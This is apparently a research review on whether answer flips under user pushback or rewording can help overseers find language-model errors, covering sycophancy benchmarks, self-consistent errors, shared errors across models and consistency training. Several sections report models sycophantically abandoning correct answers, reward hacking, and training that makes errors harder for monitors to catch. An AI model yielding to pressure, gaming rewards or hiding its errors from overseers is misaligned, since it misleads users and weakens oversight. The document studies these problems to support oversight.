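A flip test counts an unchanged answer as good, but that is right only if the user has given the model no good reason to change it. Pulipaka and colleagues use separate rules for cases with and without such a reason. In their example, a manager suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. If the manager says only "I need you to take my side", the model should keep saying that nobody has shown intent. If the manager produces a verified message in which the colleague admits it, the model should change its view, and it fails if it refuses.

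Researchers wrote 55 scenarios in which changing position was the correct response, and scored GPT-5.6-Luna's conversations with SYCON-Bench's method. The method recorded flips in 25 of them, so a model could improve its score on such a test by ignoring evidence.

The line between pressure and evidence isn't always sharp, because even a bare objection carries some information if users object more often to wrong answers than to right ones. Suppose they object to 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. An objection then divides the odds that the answer is right by four:

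$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{objection})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{objection})}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{0.10}{0.40}.$$

A model that was 95% sure should still be 83% sure and keep its answer, while one that was 70% sure should drop to 37% and, if there are only two possible answers, switch. So some of the extra movement that Huang and Zhang found on undecided questions is reasonable. The same reasoning doesn't justify giving in when a user repeats one sentence for the fourth time, since the repetition adds almost no evidence.

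A changed answer is harder to judge when the alteration is an argument for a wrong option, because a model that can't check the argument might be right to give it some weight. In the experiment by Nikeghbal and colleagues, flip rates ranged from 20.9% in elementary mathematics, where a model can redo the sum, to 80.8% in a subject called moral disputes. A model that gives up a correct sum for a bad argument has plainly failed, but it is less clear how firmly a model should hold a view on a disputed moral question.

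In Huang and Zhang's second set of questions, models must say whether a counter ends up above or below some number after many rounds of simple arithmetic, which they can check by redoing the calculation. After the fairly confident opinion, Sonnet 4.6 was 51 percentage points more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one. Most of the challenges and opinions led it to write out the calculation again, and it then usually reached the right answer. Haiku 4.5 mostly switched without showing any work, and was 16.5 points more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one. After a plain "Are you sure?", however, it was 17.5 points more likely to abandon a wrong answer.

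A flip in Sonnet 4.6 therefore suggests to an overseer that the first answer was wrong, whereas a flip in Haiku 4.5 can suggest that it was right or wrong, depending on what the user said.

The result also depends on what the model has already written. Huang and Zhang replaced Sonnet 4.6's answers to 21 of these problems with prepared ones. When the prepared answer included a full, correct derivation, pressure made the model abandon the right answer only 4 to 6 points more often than the control did, compared with 17 to 32 points when the prepared answer gave just the result. But a derivation containing a deliberate mistake also made the model less likely to correct the wrong answer it led to, by 29 and 41 points under two of the challenges. The effect was less consistent in Haiku 4.5, which under some opinions gave up answers with a derivation more readily than answers without one.

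### The case for a standard test

A flip test can still be useful. The speeds and slopes in a treadmill test for heart patients are a convention, and they don't cover every strain a heart might face. The test works because every patient gets the same one and doctors know how earlier patients with similar results fared. An overseer could likewise apply a fixed, published set of alterations to answers that someone has already graded, find out how often the ones that flip are wrong, and then use the same set on new answers. The measurement has to be repeatable, but it doesn't have to find the true minimum over all possible questions.

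There is some evidence that flip tests can be repeatable within one kind of alteration. In Huang and Zhang's study, different opinions gave consistent results about which models were movable, and different challenges were also consistent with one another. In the experiment by Nikeghbal and colleagues, the model being challenged explained 77% of the variation in flip rates, while the model that wrote the argument explained 12%. Both results concern models, but an overseer would need the same consistency for individual answers.

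A published result should include the full list of alterations, the limit on attempts and, if the tester adapts, the model that played the user. Several less obvious details can change the result as much as the choice of model can.

| Detail | What happened when researchers changed it |
|---|---|
| Exact wording | Huang and Zhang used two versions of one mild challenge, and the effect on Sonnet 5 differed by 20 points |
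| Place of the formatting instruction | Gupta and colleagues moved it from the objection to the question, which raised flips by 19 points in one small model and lowered them by 8 in another |
| General instructions to the model | Pulipaka and colleagues told Gemini 3.8 Flash to put accuracy first, and its sycophancy failures fell from 64% to 7% |
| Grader | Pulipaka and colleagues had two models grade identical replies to SycEval's objections, and one found 93 flips in 400 while the other found 40 |

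The result of a pushback test also needs a matched control, in which the model sees its earlier answer and is simply asked to answer again. In the arithmetic problems, Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers when the user said only "answer again". Three other models changed at most 1.1% of their answers on their hardest problems, although asking them afresh would have produced a different answer 27% to 41% of the time. Seeing their earlier answer made them repeat it. Using fresh repetitions to estimate the noise in the pushback test would therefore have subtracted far too much.

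Huang and Zhang recommend reporting results separately for decided and undecided questions and, where there is an answer key, for flips towards and away from the correct answer. The second distinction can matter a great deal, since 46 of the 93 flips that the stricter grader found in SycEval's conversations went from wrong to right.

Developers can also train a model to pass a fixed set of alterations. Testers can guard against this by holding back some alterations of the same kind. Huang and Zhang did something similar to check their main result, using new paraphrases of every line and 80 new questions. The models still ranked differently on opinions than on challenges, though the gap between the correlations within each kind of line and those between the two kinds shrank from 0.86 to 0.65.

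## Whether stable answers are correct

A trial with a high fragility index can still be wrong. Suppose researchers give a useless drug to 5,000 patients who are slightly healthier than the 5,000 in the control group, and 400 treated patients die, compared with 500 in the control group. The index is about 40, far above the values that reviewers call fragile. A trial ten times as large with the same bias would have an index of about 800, and its conclusion would be just as wrong.

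An overseer can safely accept an answer because it stays the same across ten rewordings of the question only if wrong answers usually change, and many don't. A model that has learned something false may repeat it however often it is asked.

### Errors that repeat

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted wrong answers that a model repeats when resampled. They took a model's answer at temperature 0 and then drew 15 more at temperature 0.5. They called a wrong answer a self-consistent error if all 15 had the same meaning as the first, and an inconsistent error if any differed.

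One study tested nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly.

Stability becomes less useful as models improve if their inconsistent errors become rarer but their self-consistent errors don't. Suppose a small model answers 1,000 questions and makes 120 inconsistent errors and 80 self-consistent ones. If all its right answers are stable, accepting only stable answers cuts the error rate among accepted answers from 20% to 9%. Suppose a larger model makes 30 inconsistent errors and 80 self-consistent ones on the same questions, and its right answers are also all stable. The same rule then cuts the error rate only from 11% to 8%.

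Tan and colleagues also tested how well various signals separated each kind of error from correct answers. The ranges below cover four models and both sets of questions.

| Signal | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| The model's own verdict on its answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
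| A classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The poor result for semantic entropy follows largely from the definition, because an answer that never varies has an entropy of zero. Ties with stable correct answers count as half, so the AUROC shouldn't exceed 0.5. A few scores did, presumably because the entropy was calculated from fresh replies. The other signals don't depend on repetition, so their drop means that self-consistent errors resemble correct answers in other ways too. The classifier did best, but it needs graded answers for training and access to the model's internals.

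### Newer models

Those models date from 2024, and most are small. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which members of a graduate computing course asked GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions very hard science questions, 50 times each. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's replies to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time, compared with 52% across all questions, so high agreement was almost useless as a sign of accuracy.

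A smaller check, with 48 questions and ten replies to each, gave mixed results for Claude models. Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong on 36% of its high-agreement answers, compared with 42% overall. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 20% and 37%, so agreement was a useful signal for that model. A few of the questions may have faulty answer keys, and error rates would be much lower on ordinary work.

Easy questions show a similar pattern. Kelly and colleagues' figures imply that, of the easy questions GPT-6.2 Astra missed at least once in four tries, it missed about five in six all four times.

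Training for conversation seems to contribute to stable errors. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on base models and 0.51 on models with further training to follow instructions. It also found that 68.4% of confident errors in the instruction-trained models came back unchanged in ten new replies.

Step-by-step reasoning has an effect as well. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two Qwen3 models that can run with reasoning on or off, so nothing else about the model differs. Each model answered every problem eight times. Althoubi then calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem match:

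$$C=\sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of wrong replies and $n_a$ is the number that give the particular wrong answer $a$. If four of six wrong replies are "12" and the other two are "15", $C$ is 14/30, or 0.47.

Reasoning raised the average $C$ in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five benchmarks. For the larger model on one set of maths problems, the average rose from 0.30 to 0.49. $C$ also rose in all nine comparisons that used only problems the model had failed at least twice with reasoning and at least twice without it. This restriction matters because the models made fewer mistakes with reasoning on, and the remaining mistakes might have come from harder problems.

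Reasoning is still useful. With it, the share of problems on which fewer than half the replies were right fell from 37% to 14%. As with larger models, errors became rarer but harder to find by repeating the question.

Choosing a more self-consistent model doesn't ensure correct answers. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) compared models with similar scores for medical knowledge, and the more self-consistent ones were more prone to a set of known medical mistakes. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict where the mistakes would occur.

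### Rewording against repeated errors

Most of these tests repeated a question in the same words. Rewording the question can work better, as it did with the one about Jay-Z. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that kept answering no to "Is 3691 a prime number?" but correctly answered yes to "Is the number 3691 prime?" On two sets of open-ended questions, the SAC3 method had AUROCs of 0.880 and 0.772, compared with 0.742 and 0.705 for repetition alone. SAC3 can also consult a second model, so rewording may not explain the whole gain.

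Ding found something similar by shuffling the options in 48 multiple-choice questions. When the order stayed the same, an average of 89% of GPT-4.1's replies to a question agreed in the main experiment. But its majority answer was the same across three different orders on only 56% of the questions. Some of its apparent certainty therefore depended on an option's position rather than its content.

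How many errors can such changes reach? Kim and colleagues tried paraphrases, different instructions and different sampling settings on two small models' wrong answers to factual questions. At least one change produced the right answer for 62% of the errors, while 36% stayed wrong throughout. (In the other 2%, the model never got the answer right but admitted uncertainty at least once.)

An overseer who can try only a few paraphrases would catch fewer than 62% of the errors by relying on one of them to produce the right answer. Even for the correctable errors, typically only 13% to 17% of the paraphrases produced the right answer, so at least one of five would produce it about 50% to 60% of the time. But a change from one wrong answer to another is also a warning, and some of the errors that were never corrected may have changed this way.

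A much simpler change, an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain, did more to reduce errors that stayed both wrong and confident. When Kim and colleagues added it, the share of such errors fell from 36% to 4%. For most of the others, the model admitted uncertainty under at least one condition. Detectors based on uncertainty missed half of the confident errors that remained.

Whether an error persists also depends on its source. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) tested 16 older open models with shuffled options, shuffled examples or paraphrases. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions, most errors persisted. On a medical benchmark, many more answers changed, which suggests that the models were guessing.

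Persistent errors can be more dangerous than unstable ones. One medical question described a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. The base version of Llama 3 8B changed its answer when the options were reordered, but the version trained to follow instructions kept choosing tetracycline, which carries known risks in pregnancy. A flip test would have flagged the base model's answer and passed the instruction-trained model's. Ganesh and colleagues found the same weakness in four common error detectors, whose scores separated stable answers from unstable ones more clearly than right answers from wrong ones.

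Overseers may be able to test a stable answer by looking for shifts too small to flip it. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) proposes replacing or neutralising individual keywords in the question and measuring how far the model's preference for its answer shifts. Because these edits can change the question's meaning, the overseer learns which words the answer depends on but still has to judge whether it should depend on them.

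### Asking a second model

A second model may not share the first one's mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. They therefore showed the first model's answer to a second model and trained another classifier on the second model's internal activity. Combining the two classifiers raised the average AUROC for detecting self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86.

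The second model's ability may matter more than its independence. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, the original classifier scored 0.825. Adding a small Llama model raised the score to 0.845, a large Qwen model to 0.869 and a large Llama model to 0.879. With the large Qwen model, the best combination gave the original classifier no weight. Llama 3.1 70B is five times the size of Qwen2.5-14B, so the 9.6% partly reflects a stronger model making fewer mistakes.

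Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the two effects. If two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the probability that both accept the same false claim is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

For two models with error rates of 10% and 5%, the probability that both are wrong is 0.5% if their errors are independent and 2.9% if the correlation between their errors is 0.36. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this probability to 2.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using a second model with an error rate of 2% reduces it to 1.7%.

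Those two correlations are the averages Gorbett and colleagues found for pairs of models from the same family and from different families, in tests of 15 open models. Pairing models from different families reduced shared acceptance of false claims only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the models' verdicts, the rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. An overseer choosing a second model should therefore give its accuracy priority over who made it.

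*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors, as did models from the same developer. If that continues, checking one model's answer against another's will become less useful as models improve.

Ding's results for GPT-4.1 and three Claude models support this concern. On questions that both GPT-4.1 and a Claude model got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time, compared with 27% to 38% expected by chance. GPT-4.1 missed about half of the 46 questions, so each Claude model repeated very roughly 25% to 40% of GPT-4.1's errors. That is well above 9.6%, but errors are more likely to match when there are only three wrong options.

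Models' errors are even more alike in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Surprising events tend to make all forecasters wrong, including humans, so they are unlikely to explain the difference.

Consulting many models doesn't remove every shared error. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 models, every model failed on the same 5.2% of problems in one maths benchmark. For each of 130 hard science questions, at least one of 52 models was right. But those questions had four options, so with that many models at least one would often be right by luck, and an overseer wouldn't know which answer to trust.

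Contradictions can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked models separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. A model that says yes to both must be wrong about one of them, so two models that both do this share an error. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, this check found between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written verdicts. It missed the rest because both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so their answers were consistent.

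### Right answers with wrong reasoning

A stable answer can also be correct while the explanation for it becomes wrong. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, had five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer questions before explaining their answers. They inserted random tokens into each question, up to a fifth of its length, and then replaced some of those tokens with ones chosen to disrupt the explanation but not the answer. Another model judged whether the new explanation was wrong.

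In one problem, Joan has nine balloons, Sally has five and Jessica has two. With nonsense text added to the problem, including the string "amps-bal", DeepSeek-R1-7B still gave the correct total of 16. Its explanation then treated "Amps-bal" as a fourth child with two balloons and arrived at 18.

Of the questions the models originally got right, 3.7% to 13.7% ended with a right answer but a wrong explanation, averaged over three sets of questions. Many other answers became wrong, so the share with a wrong explanation was higher among answers that stayed right, at roughly 6% to 23%. A test that looked only for changed answers would have missed all of these wrong explanations.

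Choosing the tokens carefully wasn't essential. For Llama 3 8B on multi-step maths problems, random insertions produced this combination 10.0% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the full method. Answering before reasoning is an unusual way to do maths, and the five models got only 10% to 25% of those problems right to begin with. Some of their right answers were probably guesses, so bad explanations for them wouldn't be surprising. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about models that reason before they answer.

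In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the altered beginning of a solution to a school maths problem and asked them to finish it. They tested five kinds of alteration, using 100 problems for each.

| Alteration to the partial solution | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| A false calculation, such as 9 × 4 = 15 | 50% to 60% in small models, much less in large ones |
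| A correct change of units, such as minutes to seconds | Over 5% even in medium-sized models |
| Missing steps | About 10% in small models |
| A false equation attributed to the problem's author | About 10% in small models |
| Irrelevant extra remarks | 0% to 6% |

Large models usually reached the right answer despite the false calculation. They may have noticed the mistake and corrected it, which would be a good reason to trust them. Or the answer may not have depended on the written steps, in which case checking those steps wouldn't show how the model reached it. The final answer is the same either way, so an overseer would have to read on to see whether the model replaced 15 with 36.

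### Flips and stability as evidence

Getting the same answer twice doesn't prove that it is correct, and getting two different answers shows that at least one is wrong but not which. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading changed answers can be when a model is under pressure. The researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku "You are wrong" and reworded the maths question, up to five times in a row. Its accuracy fell from 80% to 50% at the lowest point. Even if every initially wrong answer had changed by then, at least 60% of the changed answers must have been right at the start. Repetition alone probably didn't cause the fall, since another model's accuracy moved by less than three percentage points when the researchers only repeated the question.

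Gentler tests flip fewer right answers, which makes each flip more informative. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and rewording flips half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones:

| | Wrong | Right | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped | 50 | 90 | 36% |
| Stable | 50 | 810 | 6% |

A flip raises the probability of an error from 10% to 36%, and stability lowers it to 6%. Suppose a better test never flips a right answer. Every flip then proves that the original answer was wrong, but 50 of the 950 stable answers (5%) are still wrong. Avoiding false alarms hardly makes stable answers more reliable, because it doesn't remove any of those 50 errors.

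## Using flips to decide which answers people check

Suppose a company's reviewers have time to read a quarter of a model's answers. They could pick those answers at random or read the ones that flipped. Flips are worth using if they lead reviewers to more errors than random selection would, even though many wrong answers never flip. But each rewording requires another call to the model, so the company has to decide how many to try.

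### How many rewordings to try

Suppose each randomly chosen perturbation has a probability $q$ of flipping a particular answer. The number of tries up to the first flip, $T$, then has

$$\text{mean}(T)=\frac{1}{q},\qquad \text{standard deviation}(T)=\frac{\sqrt{1-q}}{q}.$$

If $q$ is 10%, the first flip comes on the tenth try on average, with a standard deviation of 9.5 tries. One in ten such answers flips on the first try, and about one in eight doesn't flip in 20 tries. An overseer who ranked answers by the number of tries to the first flip would therefore often get the order wrong. For example, an answer with a $q$ of 20% is twice as fragile as one with a $q$ of 10%, but it takes more tries to flip 29% of the time and the same number 7% of the time.

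A more reliable method is to try the same number of rewordings on every answer and count the flips. With ten rewordings each, the more fragile of these two answers has fewer flips only 16% of the time, but the two tie 21% of the time.

An answer that never flips may still be fragile. The probability of seeing no flips in $n$ tries is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest flip probability that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

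$$q_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Tries without a flip | Highest plausible flip probability |
|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Bao and colleagues used seven rewordings per problem, which was enough to find a correlation across 500 problems because much of the noise averages out. An overseer judging one answer can't average across problems, and an answer that stays the same under seven rewordings might still flip on a third of all rewordings.

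The table's figures also hold only if the rewordings are all different. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) had a model write two paraphrases of each of 200 questions, and for 138 of the questions the two were identical. At temperature 0, a duplicate paraphrase will nearly always get the same answer, which makes the answer look steadier than it is. If seven requests produce only three distinct paraphrases, the highest plausible flip probability rises from 35% to 63%.

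### A thousand answers to review

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. The overseer flags every answer that flips at least twice in ten rewordings, which includes 60 of the wrong answers and 180 of the right ones. If reviewers recognise every error they read, they find 60 errors in the 240 flagged answers. The other 40 errors remain among the 760 answers that nobody reads.

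If the reviewers had picked 240 answers at random, they would have found about 24 errors, so using the flag helps them find two and a half times as many errors for the same number of checks. The next table shows how this changes when errors are rarer but 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones are still flagged.

| Wrong answers in 1,000 | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Answers read per error found | Errors missed | Unread answers per missed error |
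|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 180 | 4 | 40 | 19 |
| 20 | 12 | 196 | 17 | 8 | 99 |
| 5 | 3 | 199 | 67 | 2 | 399 |

In the bottom row, reviewers who read flagged answers still find about three times as many errors as they would by reading the same number at random. But they have to read 67 flagged answers for each error they find, and people who see dozens of correct answers in a row may stop reading carefully.

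Whether the flag is worth using also depends on how much an error costs. Suppose paying someone to read an answer costs $2. With 100 errors in 1,000 answers, reading the flagged answers pays off if an error costs more than $8, and reading the unflagged ones pays off if an error costs more than $38. The flag is therefore useful only when an error costs between $8 and $38, since below that range no answers are worth reading and above it all of them are. With five errors in 1,000, the range runs from about $135 to $800. These figures leave out the cost of the rewordings, which require 10,000 extra replies in this example.

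The cutoff of two flips is arbitrary, and an overseer would need graded answers to choose a better one. A cutoff that suits one task probably won't transfer to another, just as Murad and colleagues' cutoff for heart trials would be unusable for trials on preterm babies.

An overseer who is short of reviewers can send doubtful questions to a stronger model instead. Bao and colleagues tested this with two small models, and choosing questions by consistency clearly beat choosing them at random for only one of the two. They describe their measures as research diagnostics and advise against using them for routing without testing them on the task in question, partly because a question that needs the stronger model could mistakenly be kept from it.

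### How election auditors use a similar count

Election officials use something like a flip count to decide how much to check. In a risk-limiting audit, they draw paper ballots at random and compare them with the reported results. The risk limit is the largest acceptable chance that the audit will let a wrong result stand.

*Checking election outcome accuracy Post-election audit sampling* (2009) asks how many corrupt vote counts could produce the wrong winner when the winner has 51% of the ballots and the runner-up has 48%. If there are 100,000 ballots, the lead is 3,000 votes. Recording a vote for the runner-up as a vote for the winner inflates the lead by two votes, so at least 1,500 ballots must be wrong for the runner-up to have really tied or won. A random sample of $n$ ballots would miss all 1,500 with a probability of about

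$$(1-0.015)^n,$$

which falls below 5% at 200 ballots and below 1% at 305.

This is close to a rule in *Auditing Australian Senate Ballots* (2016), which puts the initial sample size for a 1% risk limit at about 10 divided by the margin. A 3% margin requires about 330 ballots and a 0.3% margin about 3,300. The total number of ballots hardly matters, so larger contests need smaller sampling fractions. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) reports this pattern in the state's pilot audits. If the sample contains errors, the auditors calculate how those errors affect the lead and may have to examine more ballots.

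The method works because officials have a fixed set of ballots to draw from and know what kinds of error each ballot can contain. *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* (2012) sorts ballots into five classes, from those that overstate a lead by two votes to those that understate it by two. *Risk-Limiting Audits by Stratified Union-Intersection Tests of Elections (SUITE)* (2018) points out that only overstatements cast doubt on the winner. Someone can also look at a paper ballot to see what the voter marked. Colorado's comparison audits do this one ballot at a time, according to *Next Steps for the Colorado Risk-Limiting Audit (CORLA) Program* (2018).

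Auditors can allow for ballots they haven't checked. In one California pilot, they calculated that errors in the provisional ballots and one excluded precinct could have inflated the lead by at most 195 votes. They included that worst case and still limited the risk of accepting a wrong result to 25% without a full hand count. This resembles comparing the fragility index with the number of patients lost to follow-up, but it guarantees a limit on the risk.

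AI answers don't meet these conditions. Nobody has a complete list of rewordings to sample from, and a flip has no fixed size that the overseer could subtract from a margin. Most importantly, a flip test compares the model only with itself, so it can miss errors the model makes consistently. Similarly, running ballots through the same machine twice might reveal a paper jam, but not that the machine credits votes to the wrong candidate.

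Election audits become difficult when results can go wrong in too many ways. Australian voters rank the candidates for the Senate, and an error can change the order in which candidates drop out. *Auditing Australian Senate Ballots* says that working out an error's effect on every possible outcome is computationally infeasible. It suggests testing one alternative result at a time, but says that this doesn't truly limit the risk. For Tasmania's 2016 contest, even that would have meant inspecting about 16,000 ballots at a 5% risk limit.

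An overseer can borrow the random check from elections, because the 760 unflagged answers in the invented example are a fixed list and a person can often find out whether an answer is right. If reviewers read 59 of them at random, they should expect to find about three errors. If they found none, the overseer could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the unflagged answers were wrong. Random checks work whatever caused the errors, so they also cover the self-consistent errors that flips miss. An overseer who uses flips should therefore reserve part of the review budget for answers that didn't flip.

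### Training models not to flip

In the invented example, flags are three times as common among wrong answers as among right ones. That ratio may not last, because developers can train models to be consistent.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) observe in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* that models often respond well to a plain question but badly when it comes with a misleading cue. A developer can therefore train the model to give the same reply with the cue as it gave without it. People then don't have to write example answers, which become outdated when the developer's guidelines change or the model improves.

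Irpan and colleagues trained models this way on questions where the user favours a wrong answer. They then measured how often the models avoided the user's wrong answer on new questions, and how accurate the models were when the user suggested no answer.

| Model | Avoided the wrong answer, before | After | Accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 76.9% | 78.7% |
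| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 81.4% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 90.3% | 89.1% |

This helps users because the models abandon fewer correct answers. But the two Gemma models became about ten points steadier while their accuracy rose by only one or two points, so the training mostly changed their responses to users rather than their knowledge. The training target is also the model's original answer, right or wrong, so the same training could teach a model to keep its wrong answers when challenged. Pushback would then be less useful for finding mistakes.

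Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* that sycophancy, contradictions and overconfidence persist because developers usually train models on one question at a time, while many faults show up only when someone compares the answers to related questions. Judging whether two answers agree is easier than writing a correct one, and often requires no answer key. But they acknowledge that a model can satisfy a consistency measure in useless ways, such as by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They therefore want developers to combine consistency training with ordinary training.

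Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, ran into this problem with a model that answers yes/no questions about chest X-rays. When they trained it only to give matching answers to paraphrases, it said "Yes" to everything and its accuracy fell to chance. They then used a combined objective,

$$\text{loss}=\text{disagreement between paraphrases}+\lambda\times\text{error against the known answer},$$

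where $\lambda$ sets how much correctness counts. This cut the flip rate on 158 questions from 14.6% to 4.4%, while accuracy went from 84.2% to 82.3%, a drop small enough to be chance.

Those percentages are less reassuring for an overseer. Before training, the model got 25 questions wrong and flipped on 23, so flips could have exposed nearly all the errors if every flip had fallen on a wrong answer. After training, it got 28 wrong and flipped on only seven, so flips would have missed at least three quarters of the errors. On a second set of 250 questions, however, the flip rate fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%, so consistency training doesn't always leave accuracy unchanged.

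The danger is greatest when a model is rewarded only for agreement. Some researchers train a model by asking a question many times and rewarding the replies that match the majority. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that under this reward the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 1, whether or not the answer is correct. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer in 60% of its replies and the right one in 40%. Ten replies would almost certainly include both answers, which would warn an overseer. Enough training on majority votes would leave only the wrong answer, so the overseer would no longer see any disagreement.

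*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows an extreme case. After long training on majority votes, a small model correctly calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a problem about a spinning wheel. Every reply agreed, so each earned the full reward. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), accuracy on new questions collapsed at about the time agreement suddenly rose. *From the Inside Out* (2026) found that agreement rose faster under training on majority votes than under training on correct answers, without a matching gain in accuracy.

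Such collapses aren't inevitable. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) tries to explain when majority votes can replace checked answers. It examines whether errors in the votes are related across a batch of questions, since unrelated errors may largely cancel out.

Consistency training can also entrench bad behaviour. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven methods on models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. Consistency training reduced reward hacking (scoring well by cheating on the task) in 63% of runs, but it reduced sycophancy in only 25% and usually made it worse.

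Africa and Mani think consistency training disrupted reward hacking because it took many different forms, but reinforced sycophancy because those replies followed one pattern of agreement and praise. This is compatible with the findings of Irpan and colleagues, who started with normal models whose replies to plain questions were mostly sound. The increase in sycophancy almost vanished in models that had already been trained to follow instructions, the kind most people use. Even so, Africa and Mani advise developers to test for bad behaviour after consistency training as well as before it.

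Training can also make a model's answers more stable by making it better at the task. *Beyond Compression* (2026) gave Qwen3-4B three paraphrases of each maths problem and 16 tries at each paraphrase. Of the problems the base model solved in at least one wording, it failed to solve 51% in another. After the developer's full training, that share fell to 6%. The share of problems the model couldn't solve in any wording also fell, from 47% to 11%. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) reports that training on difficult paraphrases increased the share of questions a model answered correctly in every wording, including on a set of questions not used to build the training data.

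Training for consistency can improve accuracy even without an answer key. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) reports that this training raised accuracy on trivia from 51.5% to 61.0% in systems that look up documents before answering. The paper acknowledges that the method can produce consistent wrong answers, but argues that these are better than inconsistent wrong answers. That may be true for a user who wants predictable behaviour, but inconsistent errors are better for an overseer because they are easier to catch.

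These studies report flips and accuracy separately, so they don't show how well flips separate right answers from wrong ones after training. A direct test would measure the AUROC of flips on the same questions before and after consistency training. Until someone does this, an overseer should recheck the flag against graded answers whenever the model changes, and should be suspicious if flips become much rarer while accuracy stays the same.

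### Where flips are most useful

The most plausible use of flips is to decide what reviewers read first. If the ranking is wrong, reviewers waste some time or an error stays where it would have been without the ranking. Random checks of the unflagged answers show how many errors the flag misses. The overseer should also compare flips with signals that are easier to get, such as the model's stated confidence, on the same graded answers. Tests of behaviour may become more valuable as reasoning becomes harder to inspect. In December 2026, AISI found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) describes this as part of a wider decline in how easily AI systems can be monitored.

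Flip rates are also useful for comparing versions of a model, because the noise in individual answers averages out. Suppose a company tests two versions on 1,000 questions with one rewording each, and their answers flip on 8% and 5% of the questions. The standard error of the difference is about 1.1 percentage points, so the gap is probably real. A sudden rise in flips after an update would be a good reason to investigate before release. A fall means little without accuracy figures, since the X-ray model that always said "Yes" would have had a flip rate of zero.

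Flips are least useful for certifying a single answer, for example to a doctor deciding on a treatment. If 59 different rewordings produce no flip, that shows only that fewer than about 5% of similar rewordings are likely to change the answer. A model that has learned something false about the treatment could give the same wrong answer all 59 times.
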